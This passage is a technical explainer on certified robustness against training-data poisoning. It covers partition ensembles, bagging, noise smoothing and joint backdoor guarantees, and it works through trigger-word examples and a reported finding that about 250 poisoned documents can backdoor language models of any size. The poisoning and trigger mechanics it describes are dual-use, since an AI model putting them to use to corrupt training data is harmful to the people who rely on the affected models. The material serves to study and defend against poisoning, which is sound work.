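The result describes what this method can prove, but the exact radius may shrink more slowly. Adding noise to the images can mask a small alteration, but larger ones need more noise, and with too much noise the base models can no longer recognise the digits. Rose and Oprea conclude that it is then better to rely on random sampling alone.

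### Triggers in the test input

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some training examples and later adds it to the test input. A radius at x does not cover this attack, because x with the trigger added is a different input.

Suppose a filter works like the majority-label classifier, except that when an incoming email contains the word "zyzzyva", the filter uses only the training emails that contain it, if there are any. None of the 100 training emails does. For an ordinary email x, the prediction is "spam" and the radius is 19 insertions, as before. Adding "zyzzyva" to x does not change the prediction, because the filter finds no matching emails and uses the full training set. But if the attacker also inserts one legitimate training email containing "zyzzyva", the filter uses only that email and returns "legitimate".

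Neither 19 insertions alone nor the extra word alone can change the prediction at x, but one insertion together with the extra word can. Separate proofs that a prediction is safe from poisoning and from altered inputs therefore do not prove that it is safe from both at once.

Researchers have responded with two different guarantees. Weber and colleagues fix an input that already contains the trigger and require the model to give it the same label whether or not the training images contained the trigger. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise applies the usual poisoning guarantee to an input that already contains the trigger. A defender can compute this guarantee's radius for an input as it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger. In the example, x with "zyzzyva" added has a radius of 0, and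 a single inserted email could indeed decide its label.

This guarantee does not cover the effect of adding the trigger to x. It can hold even if the trigger changes a cleanly trained model's prediction.

The other guarantee closes that gap by letting the training set and the test input vary together:

f_x′(D′) = f_x(D) for every D′ within distance R of D and every x′ within distance r of x.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses this definition and points out that some earlier work on backdoors certified a weaker property. Rose and Oprea's threat vector also describes a joint attack whenever ε_te is above zero.

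A joint guarantee covers changes to both the training data and the test input, so it needs a budget for each or a rule for combining them. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses a single budget for the number of altered values, in which a training pixel, a training label and a test pixel each count as one unit. Replacing one MNIST image and its label can then use up 785 units, so a radius in this unit looks far larger than the same protection counted in images.

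Joint guarantees are still weak. Rose and Oprea tested images of 1s and 7s, allowing each poisoned image and the test image to move by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training images (about 260) poisoned, their method kept a certified accuracy of just over 45%, which is less than the roughly 50% that always guessing the same digit would score. Weber and colleagues' method could not certify anything useful beyond 0.5%. At that rate, about 65 images can each move by 1, which is already a combined change of √65, or about 8, in the unit Weber and colleagues use.

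### Counts and percentages

Rose and Oprea give the number of poisoned examples as a percentage of the training set, while Levine and Feizi mostly use counts. Converting between them requires knowing the denominator. If an attacker adds 19 emails to a clean set of 100, the attack is 19% of the clean set but 16% of the enlarged training set.

The radius is sometimes more informative as a fraction of one class than of the whole training set, because an attacker who wants to change one prediction may need to distort only one class. Levine and Feizi's general method has a median radius of 20 insertions or deletions on a collection of traffic signs and 9 on CIFAR-10. The traffic signs fall into 43 classes averaging about 900 images each, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class. The median radius is therefore about 2% of an average traffic sign class, but only about 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 class.

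A percentage also makes it easy to compare datasets of different sizes, but the comparison assumes that a larger dataset takes proportionally more poison to corrupt. This is nearly true for the majority-label classifier, whose radius rises from 19 insertions to 199 when the training set has 600 spam emails and 400 legitimate ones. It is false for the filter with the special word. One inserted email is enough to make the trigger work, whether the training set has a hundred emails or a million, as long as no other email contains the word.

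Large language models seem to behave more like the second filter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports backdoor attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

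Where such an attack succeeds, the exact radius must be below 250 documents at all of those sizes. As a share of the training data, this upper limit shrinks more than twentyfold from the smallest dataset to the largest. A developer who assumed that a large model tolerates the same percentage of poisoned documents as a small one could overestimate the large model's protection by a similar factor.

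## Radii from models trained on separate parts of the data

A defender can account for every dataset an attacker could produce by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and having the models vote. Changing one example then affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote, however the attacker corrupts the example. The defender can certify a prediction by counting how many votes would need to change to alter it.

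Levine and Feizi call this method Deep Partition Aggregation. It was, to their knowledge in 2020, the first certified defence against arbitrary insertions and deletions. Several later methods build on it.

### From datasets to votes

The defender chooses a number of parts, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each example into a whole number. The defender divides that number by k, and the remainder determines the example's part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values sum to 100,007 goes to part 7.

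The defender then trains one base model on each part, and the ensemble predicts by majority vote. Each class has a fixed index, and if classes tie, the one with the smallest index wins.

Inserting or deleting one example changes only the part that its hash assigns it to. The other k − 1 parts stay the same, so training on them produces the same models, which cast the same votes. An attacker who makes a total of r insertions and deletions can therefore alter at most r parts and change at most r votes.

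It doesn't matter how the altered models behave. In the worst case, each of them used to vote for the winner and now votes for the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two votes. After r changes the lead has shrunk by at most 2r, so the prediction is safe if the lead was at least 2r, or more than 2r if the runner-up would win a tie. The largest r that meets this condition is

⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

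where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and the maximum runs over every other class c′. The term t_c′ is 1 if c′ has a smaller class index than c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

If 50 models cast 30 votes for one class, 14 for a second and 6 for a third, the winner leads by 16. If the winner has a smaller index than the runner-up, the radius is 16/2 = 8, because eight changes can at worst produce a 22–22 tie, which the winner wins on index. If the runner-up has the smaller index, the radius is 15/2 rounded down, which is 7, because seven changes leave the winner ahead by at least 23 to 21. The third class would need 12 changes even to tie, so it doesn't affect the radius.

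These radii are measured in symmetric difference, which counts a modified example as two changes. Modifying an image can change its pixel sum and move it to another part, which affects two models. A radius of 7 therefore guarantees that the prediction withstands only 3 modifications, and a radius of 8 guarantees 4.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and designs each inserted image to land in a chosen part. The attacker does best by putting one image in each of several parts whose models vote for the winning class, because even a thousand poisoned images in one part can change only one vote.

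### Keeping each example inside its part

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples in file order, the first to part 0, the second to part 1 and so on, inserting one example at the top would move every later example to the next part, and all 50 models could change. A rule that uses the size of the dataset or the content of other examples can fail in the same way.

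An example can also affect models trained on other parts of the data through preprocessing. Levine and Feizi found this problem in training code they had adapted from earlier work. The code rescaled every image using constants calculated from the whole training set, so an inserted image could slightly change the input to every model. They instead calculated the constants separately for each part.

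The proof also requires that training on an unaltered part always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. They use each part's number as its seed so that the models don't all start from the same random values. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, using one shared seed instead lowered the median radius only slightly, from 448 to 443.

### Choosing the number of parts

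Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about k/2. With 50 parts, the limit is 25 for the class that wins every tie and 24 for all the others. Using more parts raises this ceiling, but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs:

| Dataset | Parts | Average examples per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius |
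|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The median radius here is the largest budget at which the ensemble classifies at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate. The ensemble with 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10 has no median radius, because it classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack.

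The best median radius on MNIST is 509 insertions or deletions, about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it is nine, or about 0.02%. A model trained on only 20 handwritten digits is still right about half the time, and its mistakes can be spread across nine wrong digits, so the correct digit usually wins the vote by a wide margin. Photographs of animals and vehicles are much harder to learn from so few examples.

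The best k depends on how large an attack the defender expects, and the median alone may not show this. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts give slightly higher certified accuracy than 250 at a budget of 10 (46.4% against 44.3%). At a budget of 20, 250 parts do much better (34.0% against 19.4%), and at 30 the 50-part ensemble can't certify any predictions.

Base models that learn from fewer examples would ease this trade-off. If a learner needs n examples to reach a certain accuracy, a training set of N examples can supply N/n parts, and the radius is roughly

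(vote gap / 2) × (N/n).

Halving n therefore doubles the radius. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) by changing only how they trained the base models. They used stronger data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered versions of its images. The new models needed half as much data to match the old ones on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. They then split the data into correspondingly more parts, and the ensemble could withstand attacks about twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on the traffic signs, at a similar certified accuracy.

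### The version for label flips

Levine and Feizi call their label-only version semi-supervised Deep Partition Aggregation because every base model can also use the images from the other parts, without their labels. A network shared by all the base models first learns to extract features from the images without using any labels. Each base model then learns to classify these features using the labels in its own part.

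If the images are trusted, the defender can also divide the data by sorting all the images by pixel values and assigning them to the parts in turn. Label flips can't change this order, although insertions would. The proof assumes that no image appears twice with different labels. This method makes the parts equal in size, whereas a hash makes some larger than others. Equal parts help because a model generally loses more from missing examples than it gains from extra ones. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, this method raised the median radius from 460 flips to 485.

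On CIFAR-10 the median radius was 25 flips with 50 parts, 124 with 250 and 392 with 1,000. The first two are almost exactly half the number of parts, so the ceiling was the main limit on the radius. The ensemble's accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.0% as the number of parts rose from 50 to 1,000.

The certificate against 5,952 label flips on handwritten 1s and 7s uses an extreme version of this approach, with only one labelled image in each of 13,007 parts. An algorithm first sorts the images into two clusters without using labels. Each base model then applies its one label to that image's whole cluster and the opposite label to the other cluster. The ensemble therefore works much like the majority-label classifier, and every test image has the same radius. The method succeeds because 1s and 7s look different enough to fall into separate clusters, so the labels are needed mainly to identify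 which digit each cluster represents.

### Finite Aggregation

In the 50-model example, 30 models vote for the winner, so an attacker with eight changes can aim each change at a different one of those models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this harder by using each example to train a fixed group of models.

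The defender chooses a number d and hashes the data into k × d small parts. The defender then uses a fixed rule to copy each part into d of k × d training subsets, and trains one model on each subset. Each model still sees about 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models.

The gain comes from counting the damage more carefully. When the attacker changes an example, all d models in its group might switch to the runner-up. The winner's lead then shrinks by two votes for each model that had voted for the winner, by one for each that had voted for a third class, and by none for each that had already voted for the runner-up. If a group of four has two votes for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for a third class, changing its example reduces the lead by at most five votes, compared with eight if all four had voted for the winner. The defender calculates this maximum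 reduction for every small part and adds up the r largest. If the sum is no greater than the lead (less one if the runner-up wins ties), and the same is true for every other rival class, the prediction is safe against r changes.

With d = 32, the 50-model example becomes 1,600 models. If the votes keep the same proportions, the lead is 512. If any group could consist entirely of models that vote for the winner, each change could reduce the lead by up to 64, and the radius is 8. If every group instead voted in the same proportions as the whole ensemble, each change would reduce the lead by about 42, and the radius would be 12. In practice, the models in some groups agree much more than those in others, and the certificate must hold even if the attacker picks the groups that can reduce the lead most.

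The measured gains are therefore smaller. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the finer count raised the radius for 38% of test images, by 1.2 on average. On MNIST with k = 1,200, it raised the radius for 58% of images, by 18 on average. Compared with Deep Partition Aggregation, certified accuracy rose by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. Accuracy on clean data stayed about the same, but the defender has to train d times as many models.

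Certified accuracy allows a different attack for each test image, and Wang and colleagues also measured how much this understates accuracy when all the images face the same attack. On CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts had a certified accuracy of 67.85% against one insertion or deletion, but no single insertion or deletion could push its accuracy over the whole test set below 68.79%.

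### Run-Off Election

Each neural network scores every class and votes for the one with the highest score. A plurality vote ignores the other scores, but Run-Off Election (Rezaei et al., 2023) uses them in a second round. The first round is an ordinary plurality vote, which selects the two leading classes. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

In the second round of the 50-model example, the six models that chose the third class vote for one of the other two. If five of them vote for the winner, the count is 35 to 15. The lead grows from 16 to 20, and overturning the result takes more than 10 changes if ties go to the winner, or more than 9 if they don't.

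The attacker has two other routes, and the certificate must cover all three. One is to eliminate the winner in the first round by raising both other classes above it. Starting from 30, 14 and 6 votes, this takes 14 changes, which can leave 16, 17 and 17. The other is to raise the third class above the runner-up and then have it beat the winner in the second round. If the models prefer the winner to the third class by 40 to 10, this takes at least 15 changes. The route that takes the fewest changes sets the radius, so the radius is 10 or 9, compared with 8 or 7 under a single vote.

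A second round can also shrink the radius. If all six models vote for the runner-up, the second round ends 30 to 20, and the radius falls to 5 or 4. In the experiments, Run-Off Election slightly reduced accuracy on clean data, and sometimes certified accuracy at small budgets, but raised certified accuracy at larger budgets. Added to Finite Aggregation, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79 percentage points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on the traffic signs. It needs no extra training, because it only counts the existing models' outputs differently.

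Rezaei and colleagues also tested a "boosted" ensemble suggested by an anonymous reviewer of their paper. The defender trains d models with different seeds on each part of the data and averages their scores to get one steadier vote per part. The table gives the certified accuracy that Wang and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Models trained | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
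|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted ensemble with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Boosted ensemble with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The last row is by far the best, but most of the improvement must come from the better base models, because adding a run-off to a boosted ensemble raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 3.70 points. The row is also inconsistent with the other results. Going from 16 to 32 models per part raised certified accuracy here by 20 points at a budget of 20, but made almost no difference on the traffic signs.

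A run-off on the original 50 models may be the better choice for a defender with limited computing power. For attack budgets of 15 or more, it certified more CIFAR-10 images than Finite Aggregation did with 1,600 models. With k = 250, training for the run-off took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with about 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

### Developments in 2026

For general poisoning of image datasets, the methods of 2020 to 2023 are still the standard. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues named all three as the state of the art, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* calls partitioning the most effective approach for images. Researchers have since improved the guarantees in narrower settings and extended the approach to other kinds of data. For example, Ghitu and Wicker certify partition ensembles for generated text.

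Mohgaonkar and colleagues estimate, for each base model, the smallest number of label flips that would make it vote for each other class, instead of assuming that one flip is enough. They then find the fewest total flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose ten models vote 9 to 1, the leading class wins ties, and changing each of its votes takes 40 flips. Counting votes alone gives a radius of 4. But the attacker has to change five votes, which takes 200 flips, so the radius is 199.

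The k/2 ceiling therefore no longer applies. On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. The advantage fades as the parts get smaller, because one flip can change the prediction of a model trained on only a few dozen labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data could have a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

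These figures come from idealised networks of infinite width, for which the number of flips needed to change a vote can be tightly bounded. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips is higher, even though it covers all test images and the newer medians cover only those the ensemble classifies correctly.

Partitioning works badly when data are scarce, as the graph paper found with networks of linked items. One example is Cora-ML, a citation network in which the task is to assign each scientific paper to one of seven subjects. Dividing the labels into 281 parts leaves about four per model, fewer than the number of subjects. With 80 parts, accuracy is about 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the labels. Dividing the links has a similar problem, because beyond about 50 parts each part has hardly any links.

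The remedy is to enlarge each part of the data using the model trained on it. The model's most confident predictions become extra training labels, or the model predicts missing links, and it is then trained again. The proof still holds because the added labels or links depend only on that part and on data the attacker can't change. The paper reports consistently larger guarantees on several graph datasets.

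*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines partitioning of the training data with random noise on the test input x, to defend against attackers who alter both. If the ensemble has 100 models, ten insertions or deletions can affect at most ten of them, so a model picked at random has at most a 10% chance of being affected. The paper adds this probability to a bound on how much a small change to x can shift the noisy prediction, which gives a guarantee against both changes together.

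## Radii from random subsampling, noise and private training

Unlike partitioning, which fixes in advance which base model each training example can influence, bagging trains each base model on a random sample. Its radius therefore depends on how likely a sample is to contain none of the attacker's examples. Other methods add random noise to the training data or the training process. In each case the proof bounds how far poisoning can shift the distribution of trained models, then shows whether a shift of that size could overturn the vote.

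### Deriving the bagging radius

Let n be the number of training examples and k the number drawn to train each base model. (In the previous section, k was the number of parts.) The defender draws the k examples at random with replacement and trains a base model on them, which then labels x. Let p₁ be the probability that the base model returns the most likely label, which is the ensemble's prediction, and p₂ the probability that it returns the runner-up. The vote gap is p₁ − p₂.

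Suppose the attacker modifies ρ examples. One draw misses all of them with probability 1 − ρ/n, and all k draws miss them with probability (1 − ρ/n)^k. A sample therefore contains poison with probability

q = 1 − (1 − ρ/n)^k.

The samples without poison are the same before and after the attack and are equally likely, so they produce the same votes. For the other samples the proof assumes the worst: all of them used to produce votes for the winner, and all of them now produce votes for the runner-up. The winner's probability falls by at most q and the runner-up's rises by at most q. The prediction is therefore safe if

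p₁ − p₂ > δ(ρ), where δ(ρ) = 2(1 − (1 − ρ/n)^k).

The argument holds for any base learner and any poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues call the worst-case assumption conservative but reasonable, since a single altered example can change the predictions of even a simple model such as logistic regression.

Suppose each sample contains 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. If an attacker modifies 100 images, 15.4% of samples contain at least one of them and the rest are clean. The prediction then cannot change if the vote gap is more than 30.7 percentage points. A unanimous vote has a gap of 100 points, so it is safe as long as more than half of the samples are clean. With 414 modified images, 50.04% of samples are clean, and with 415 only 49.95% are, so bagging can certify at most 414 modified images here.

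This ceiling is roughly 0.69 × n/k. Samples of 30 images would raise it to 1,370, but the base models would be less accurate and agree less often.

Partitioning MNIST into parts of 100 images would give 600 models. A unanimous vote among them has a radius of about 300 insertions or deletions, but only 150 modifications. This is lower than bagging's 414 partly because a modified image can move from one part to another and so affect two models. The rest of the difference arises because some of bagging's random samples contain several poisoned images but still cast only one vote, whereas an attacker facing a partition can put each poisoned image in a different part. Real votes are rarely unanimous, so comparing these maximum radii isn't enough to tell which method certifies more.

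Bagging also requires, unlike partitioning, that the attacker not know the random draws, though the attacker may know the dataset, the learner and k. An attacker who learned the random seed beforehand could work out which positions in the file the defender will draw most often and put the poison there.

### Attacks that change the size of the dataset

Insertions and deletions change the number of examples from n to n′, which changes the probability of every clean sample. A particular list of k examples has probability 1/n^k under the original dataset and 1/n′^k under the poisoned one. Each clean sample therefore becomes less likely when the attacker inserts examples and more likely when the attacker deletes them.

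Let m be the number of examples that the two datasets share. The clean votes keep their proportions but change in weight by a factor of (n/n′)^k. With the same worst-case assumption about all other samples, the winner's probability after the attack is at least

(n/n′)^k × (p₁ − 1 + (m/n)^k),

and the runner-up's is at most

(n/n′)^k × p₂ + 1 − (m/n′)^k.

The winner stays ahead if the first quantity exceeds the second, which simplifies to

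p₁ − p₂ > 1 + (n′/n)^k − 2(m/n)^k.

An attacker with budget ρ can reduce m to max(n, n′) − ρ. Jia and colleagues evaluate the condition at the worst n′ between n − ρ and n + ρ, and return the largest ρ for which it still holds. They find this ρ by binary search and need to check at most two values of n′ at each step. Their version of the condition also subtracts two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/n^k.

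Setting n′ = n gives the formula for modifications. Whenever that formula can certify anything, n′ = n is also the worst case, so an attacker who may insert, delete and modify can do no more damage than one who only modifies. Accordingly, Jia and colleagues' experiments show the same certified accuracy for modifications as for arbitrary mixtures of the three.

### Other ways of drawing the sample

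Chen and colleagues generalise the argument to any random rule for choosing a subset of the training data. Their Theorem 1 uses four quantities. Let a be the probability that a subset of D contains an example the attacker removed or altered, and b the probability that a subset of the poisoned dataset contains an example the attacker added or altered. Poisoning may also change the probability of choosing a given clean subset. Let π₁ and π₂ be the smallest and largest factors by which it can do so. The prediction is safe if

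π₁(p₁ − a) ≥ π₂p₂ + b.

The left side is the least support the winner can keep, and the right side is the most the runner-up can reach. Under the theorem, a tie is safe. If π₁ = π₂ = π, the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ ≥ a + b/π.

They apply the theorem to three sampling rules. The defender can draw with replacement, as above, draw without replacement, so that no example appears twice in a sample, or use binomial selection, which includes each example independently with probability k/n, so that the sample size varies. For modifications, δ(ρ) is twice the probability that a sample contains poison under all three rules, and a unanimous vote is safe as long as at least half of the samples are clean.

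| Rule | Probability that a sample avoids ρ modified examples | Highest radius, n = 13,007 and k = 10 | Highest radius, n = 60,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement | (1 − ρ/n)^k | 871 | 414 |
| Without replacement | C(n − ρ, k) / C(n, k) | 870 | 414 |
| Binomial selection | (1 − k/n)^ρ | 901 | 415 |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. The sampling rule matters little unless samples are very small. Binomial selection then has a slight advantage, but some samples may be too small to learn from. In a test with 1,000 samples averaging ten images of 1s and 7s, more than 994 contained over three images, and the models trained on these were right more than 80% of the time.

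The printed formula for sampling without replacement contains an error. The probability of choosing a particular subset is 1/C(n, k), as the main text of the paper states, but the appendix writes C(n, k). This turns π upside down, and the mistake carries over into the published δ(ρ). The correct formula has the same form as the one for sampling with replacement:

δ = 1 + C(n′, k)/C(n, k) − 2C(m, k)/C(n, k).

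If the attack leaves the size of the dataset unchanged, π is 1 and the error has no effect. The error also doesn't matter against an attacker who may insert, delete and modify examples, because the worst case is again n′ = n. But for an attacker who only inserts examples, the printed δ never exceeds 0.25, so any prediction with a larger vote gap would appear safe from unlimited insertions.

The majority-label classifier is a small example of the problem. When each sample contains one email, a base model returns that email's label, so bagging the dataset of 60 spam and 40 legitimate emails reproduces this classifier, with a vote gap of 0.2. If ties count as unsafe, the correct formula certifies 19 insertions, which is the exact radius found earlier. The printed formula certifies 38, although inserting 20 legitimate emails is enough to create a tie.

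Chen and colleagues also consider a defender who knows that certain training examples are clean. The defender can then train every base model on all of those examples plus a random sample of the rest. Certified accuracy rose at every budget as the number of known clean examples grew, and it rose most when the samples were small.

In one experiment, only images of the digit 9 could be poisoned. Each base model decided whether an image was a 9, and if it was not, a shared classifier identified the digit. That classifier had trained only on the clean digits, so no attack could affect it, and its accuracy reached 99.1%. This arrangement had higher certified accuracy than ordinary bagging at every poisoning budget.

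### Estimating the vote probabilities

All of these formulas use the exact probabilities p₁ and p₂. To compute these probabilities for MNIST, the defender would have to train a model on each of the 60,000^100 possible samples. Instead, the defender trains N models and uses their votes to estimate a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂.

The bound is simple to calculate when all N models vote for the same class. If that class has true probability p, this happens with probability p^N. At 99.9% confidence the defender accepts an error probability of 0.001 and divides it among the ten classes, because each needs its own bound. With 1,000 models, the lower bound on p₁ is the p for which p^1000 = 0.0001, about 0.9908. The runner-up could have the remaining 0.92%, so the vote gap is at least 98.2 points and the certified radius is 403 instead of 414.

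The same 1,000 models can certify many test inputs, but each bound then needs a smaller error probability if all of them are to hold together. Jia and colleagues divide the 0.001 equally among the test inputs, which makes the probability of even one wrong radius in the whole set at most 0.1%. For a unanimous vote on MNIST with samples of 100, the radii are:

| Models trained | Radius for a single test input | Radius if 10,000 test inputs share the error probability |
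|---|---|---|
| 100 | 317 | 241 |
| 1,000 | 403 | 393 |
| 10,000 | 413 | 412 |
| No limit | 414 | 414 |

Raising the confidence level for a single input from 99.9% to 99.99% reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 403 to 400. Jia and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended only weakly on the confidence level.

Uncertainty about the votes matters much more if the attacker can only delete examples. If every possible sample led to the same label, the attacker could delete all but one example without changing the prediction. But even after 1,000 unanimous votes, nearly 1% of samples could still lead to another label. Deleting the right examples might make those samples far more common, so the certified radius against deletions is only about 2,350.

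A radius of 403 holds only with high probability, because an unlucky set of random draws can make p₁ look larger than it is. If the bounds are right, the guarantee covers every attack within the radius.

The guarantee also concerns the label with the highest true probability, which a vote among 1,000 models only estimates. An attack at the edge of the radius could leave that label barely ahead, and if the defender retrained 1,000 models on the poisoned data, the runner-up might get more votes by chance. The certification procedure would normally abstain on such a close vote, but a defender who just took the most frequent label could get a different prediction. A partition ensemble has neither problem, because its radius comes from an exact count of the votes of the models that make the prediction.

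### Results from 2020

With 1,000 models, each trained on a random sample of 100 examples, Jia and colleagues' method reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 arbitrary insertions, deletions or modifications of training examples. For that share of the test digits, the predicted label was correct and its estimated lead over the next label was more than about 31 percentage points.

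CIFAR-10 was harder, as it was for partitioning. Jia and colleagues used samples of 500 photographs, which limits the radius to 69 of the 50,000 training photographs even when the vote is unanimous. Certified accuracy improved considerably when the base models used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This also allowed samples of 100. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that nobody poisoned ImageNet.

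They also compared bagging with two earlier approaches, using only the 1s and 7s. One adds random noise to the data, and the other uses differentially private training. They chose settings that gave all three similar accuracy without an attack. With 50 poisoned images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the other two had zero. Bagging was also faster, because the other two trained every model on the whole dataset. Both earlier approaches have improved since.

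### Noise on labels and pixels

A defender can also add random noise to each example's contribution instead of leaving examples out. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies this to labels. In the two-class case, the defender flips each training label with some probability, trains on the result, and predicts the label that is most likely over all the random flips.

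Suppose the noise flips each training label with probability 0.3. A label that was originally "spam" stays "spam" with probability 0.7 and becomes "legitimate" with probability 0.3. If the attacker has already flipped the label, these probabilities are swapped. One flip by the attacker can therefore make any particular noisy version of the dataset at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely, and r flips can make it at most (0.7/0.3)^r times as likely.

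If the winning label has 99% of the vote, the noisy datasets that lead to the other label have a combined probability of 1%. Four flips can raise this to at most 30%, which is too little to change the prediction, but five could in principle raise it to 69%. With a flip probability of 0.4, the ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.5, and the same vote withstands nine flips. More noise helps in this calculation only if the vote stays at 99%, and with a flip probability of 0.5 the labels carry no information. The bound is pessimistic because r flips make some of the noisy datasets much less than 2.33^r times as likely.

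Such a method usually requires training many models, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found a formula that avoids this for classifiers based on linear regression. According to Rose and Oprea, the formula is faster but certifies a smaller radius.

Weber and colleagues' method, RAB, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image. It then applies Cohen and colleagues' test-time formula to the whole training set instead of a single input. The resulting radius is the Euclidean distance that the entire training set can move without changing the prediction. With σ = 1 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius is 2.33.

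If the attacker moves each of r images by a distance of 1, the training set moves by √r. A radius of 2.33 therefore covers five such images. To cover 65 images with the same vote, the defender would need noise of strength 3.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No model could learn to recognise digits from images that noisy. RAB does cover a very faint change to all the training images at once, which bagging can't cover because it would count every image as corrupted.

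### Combining noise with sampling

Sampling reduces the number of poisoned examples that reach a base model, and noise weakens the ones that do. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines them by drawing samples as in bagging, then replacing pixel values and labels at random with some probability. Its certificate holds up to a limit on both the number of poisoned examples and the number of values changed in each. This makes it useful against an attacker who adds a small patch to some images, but not against one who brightens every pixel slightly, because that changes all 784 values. BagFlip also treats the label as one more pixel with the same possible values, so it can't handle changed labels in a ten-class problem whose pixels are only black or white.

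Each combination of noise and attacker used to require its own proof. Rose and Oprea (2026) developed a method that assembles the proof from standard parts using f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The most familiar is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. If poisoning moves the distribution of noisy samples by a total variation distance of τ, the vote gap shrinks by at most 2τ. For bagging without noise, τ is q, the probability that a sample contains poison, so the condition is the same as before.

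With noise, a sample that contains poison is no longer a total loss. Suppose the attacker can move each poisoned image by a distance of at most ε, and the defender adds Gaussian noise of strength σ. If a sample contains s poisoned images, the attack moves it by at most ε√s, and the noisy versions before and after differ by a total variation distance of at most

2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. Averaging this over the possible values of s gives τ. With s = 0 the distance is zero, and as ε grows it approaches 1, which is the value bagging assumes for every sample with poison in it.

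One of Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST uses samples of 100 images and noise with σ = 0.5. If 600 digits, 1% of the training set, are poisoned, about 63% of samples contain poison, so bagging alone can't certify even a unanimous vote. If each poisoned image can move by at most 1, the total variation distance is only 0.48, and a vote gap of more than 96 percentage points is safe. If each can move by 2, the distance rises to 0.62, and no vote gap is large enough. This is why the benefit of limiting movement, described earlier, had almost vanished when images could move by 2.

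The label-flipping argument relied on likelihood ratios, which total variation discards. Rose and Oprea therefore mainly use hockey-stick divergences, which are based on the largest value of P(A) − βQ(A) over all events A, where P and Q are the two distributions. Setting β = 1 gives total variation, and larger values measure how much of the difference remains after allowing for a ratio of β. Their method bounds these divergences for every β, then searches for the vote shares that satisfy all the bounds and give the winning class the smallest lead. If that lead is positive, the prediction is safe. The search has only three unknowns: the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes combined.

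In the experiments, bagging without noise was always more accurate when there was no attack. Gaussian noise was usually the best choice of noise, though uniform noise could do about as well at low poisoning rates when the limit applied to the sum of the pixel changes. Random labels improved on plain bagging only in two-class problems, because the learner has no information other than the label about what an image shows. On the 1s and 7s, strong noise on both pixels and labels extended the certified radius to 3.5% of the training set, whereas plain bagging with the same samples of 30 images can never exceed 2.3%. However, the larger radius is valid only if the attack changes no image by more than 1, while the radius for plain bagging covers arbitrary replacements.

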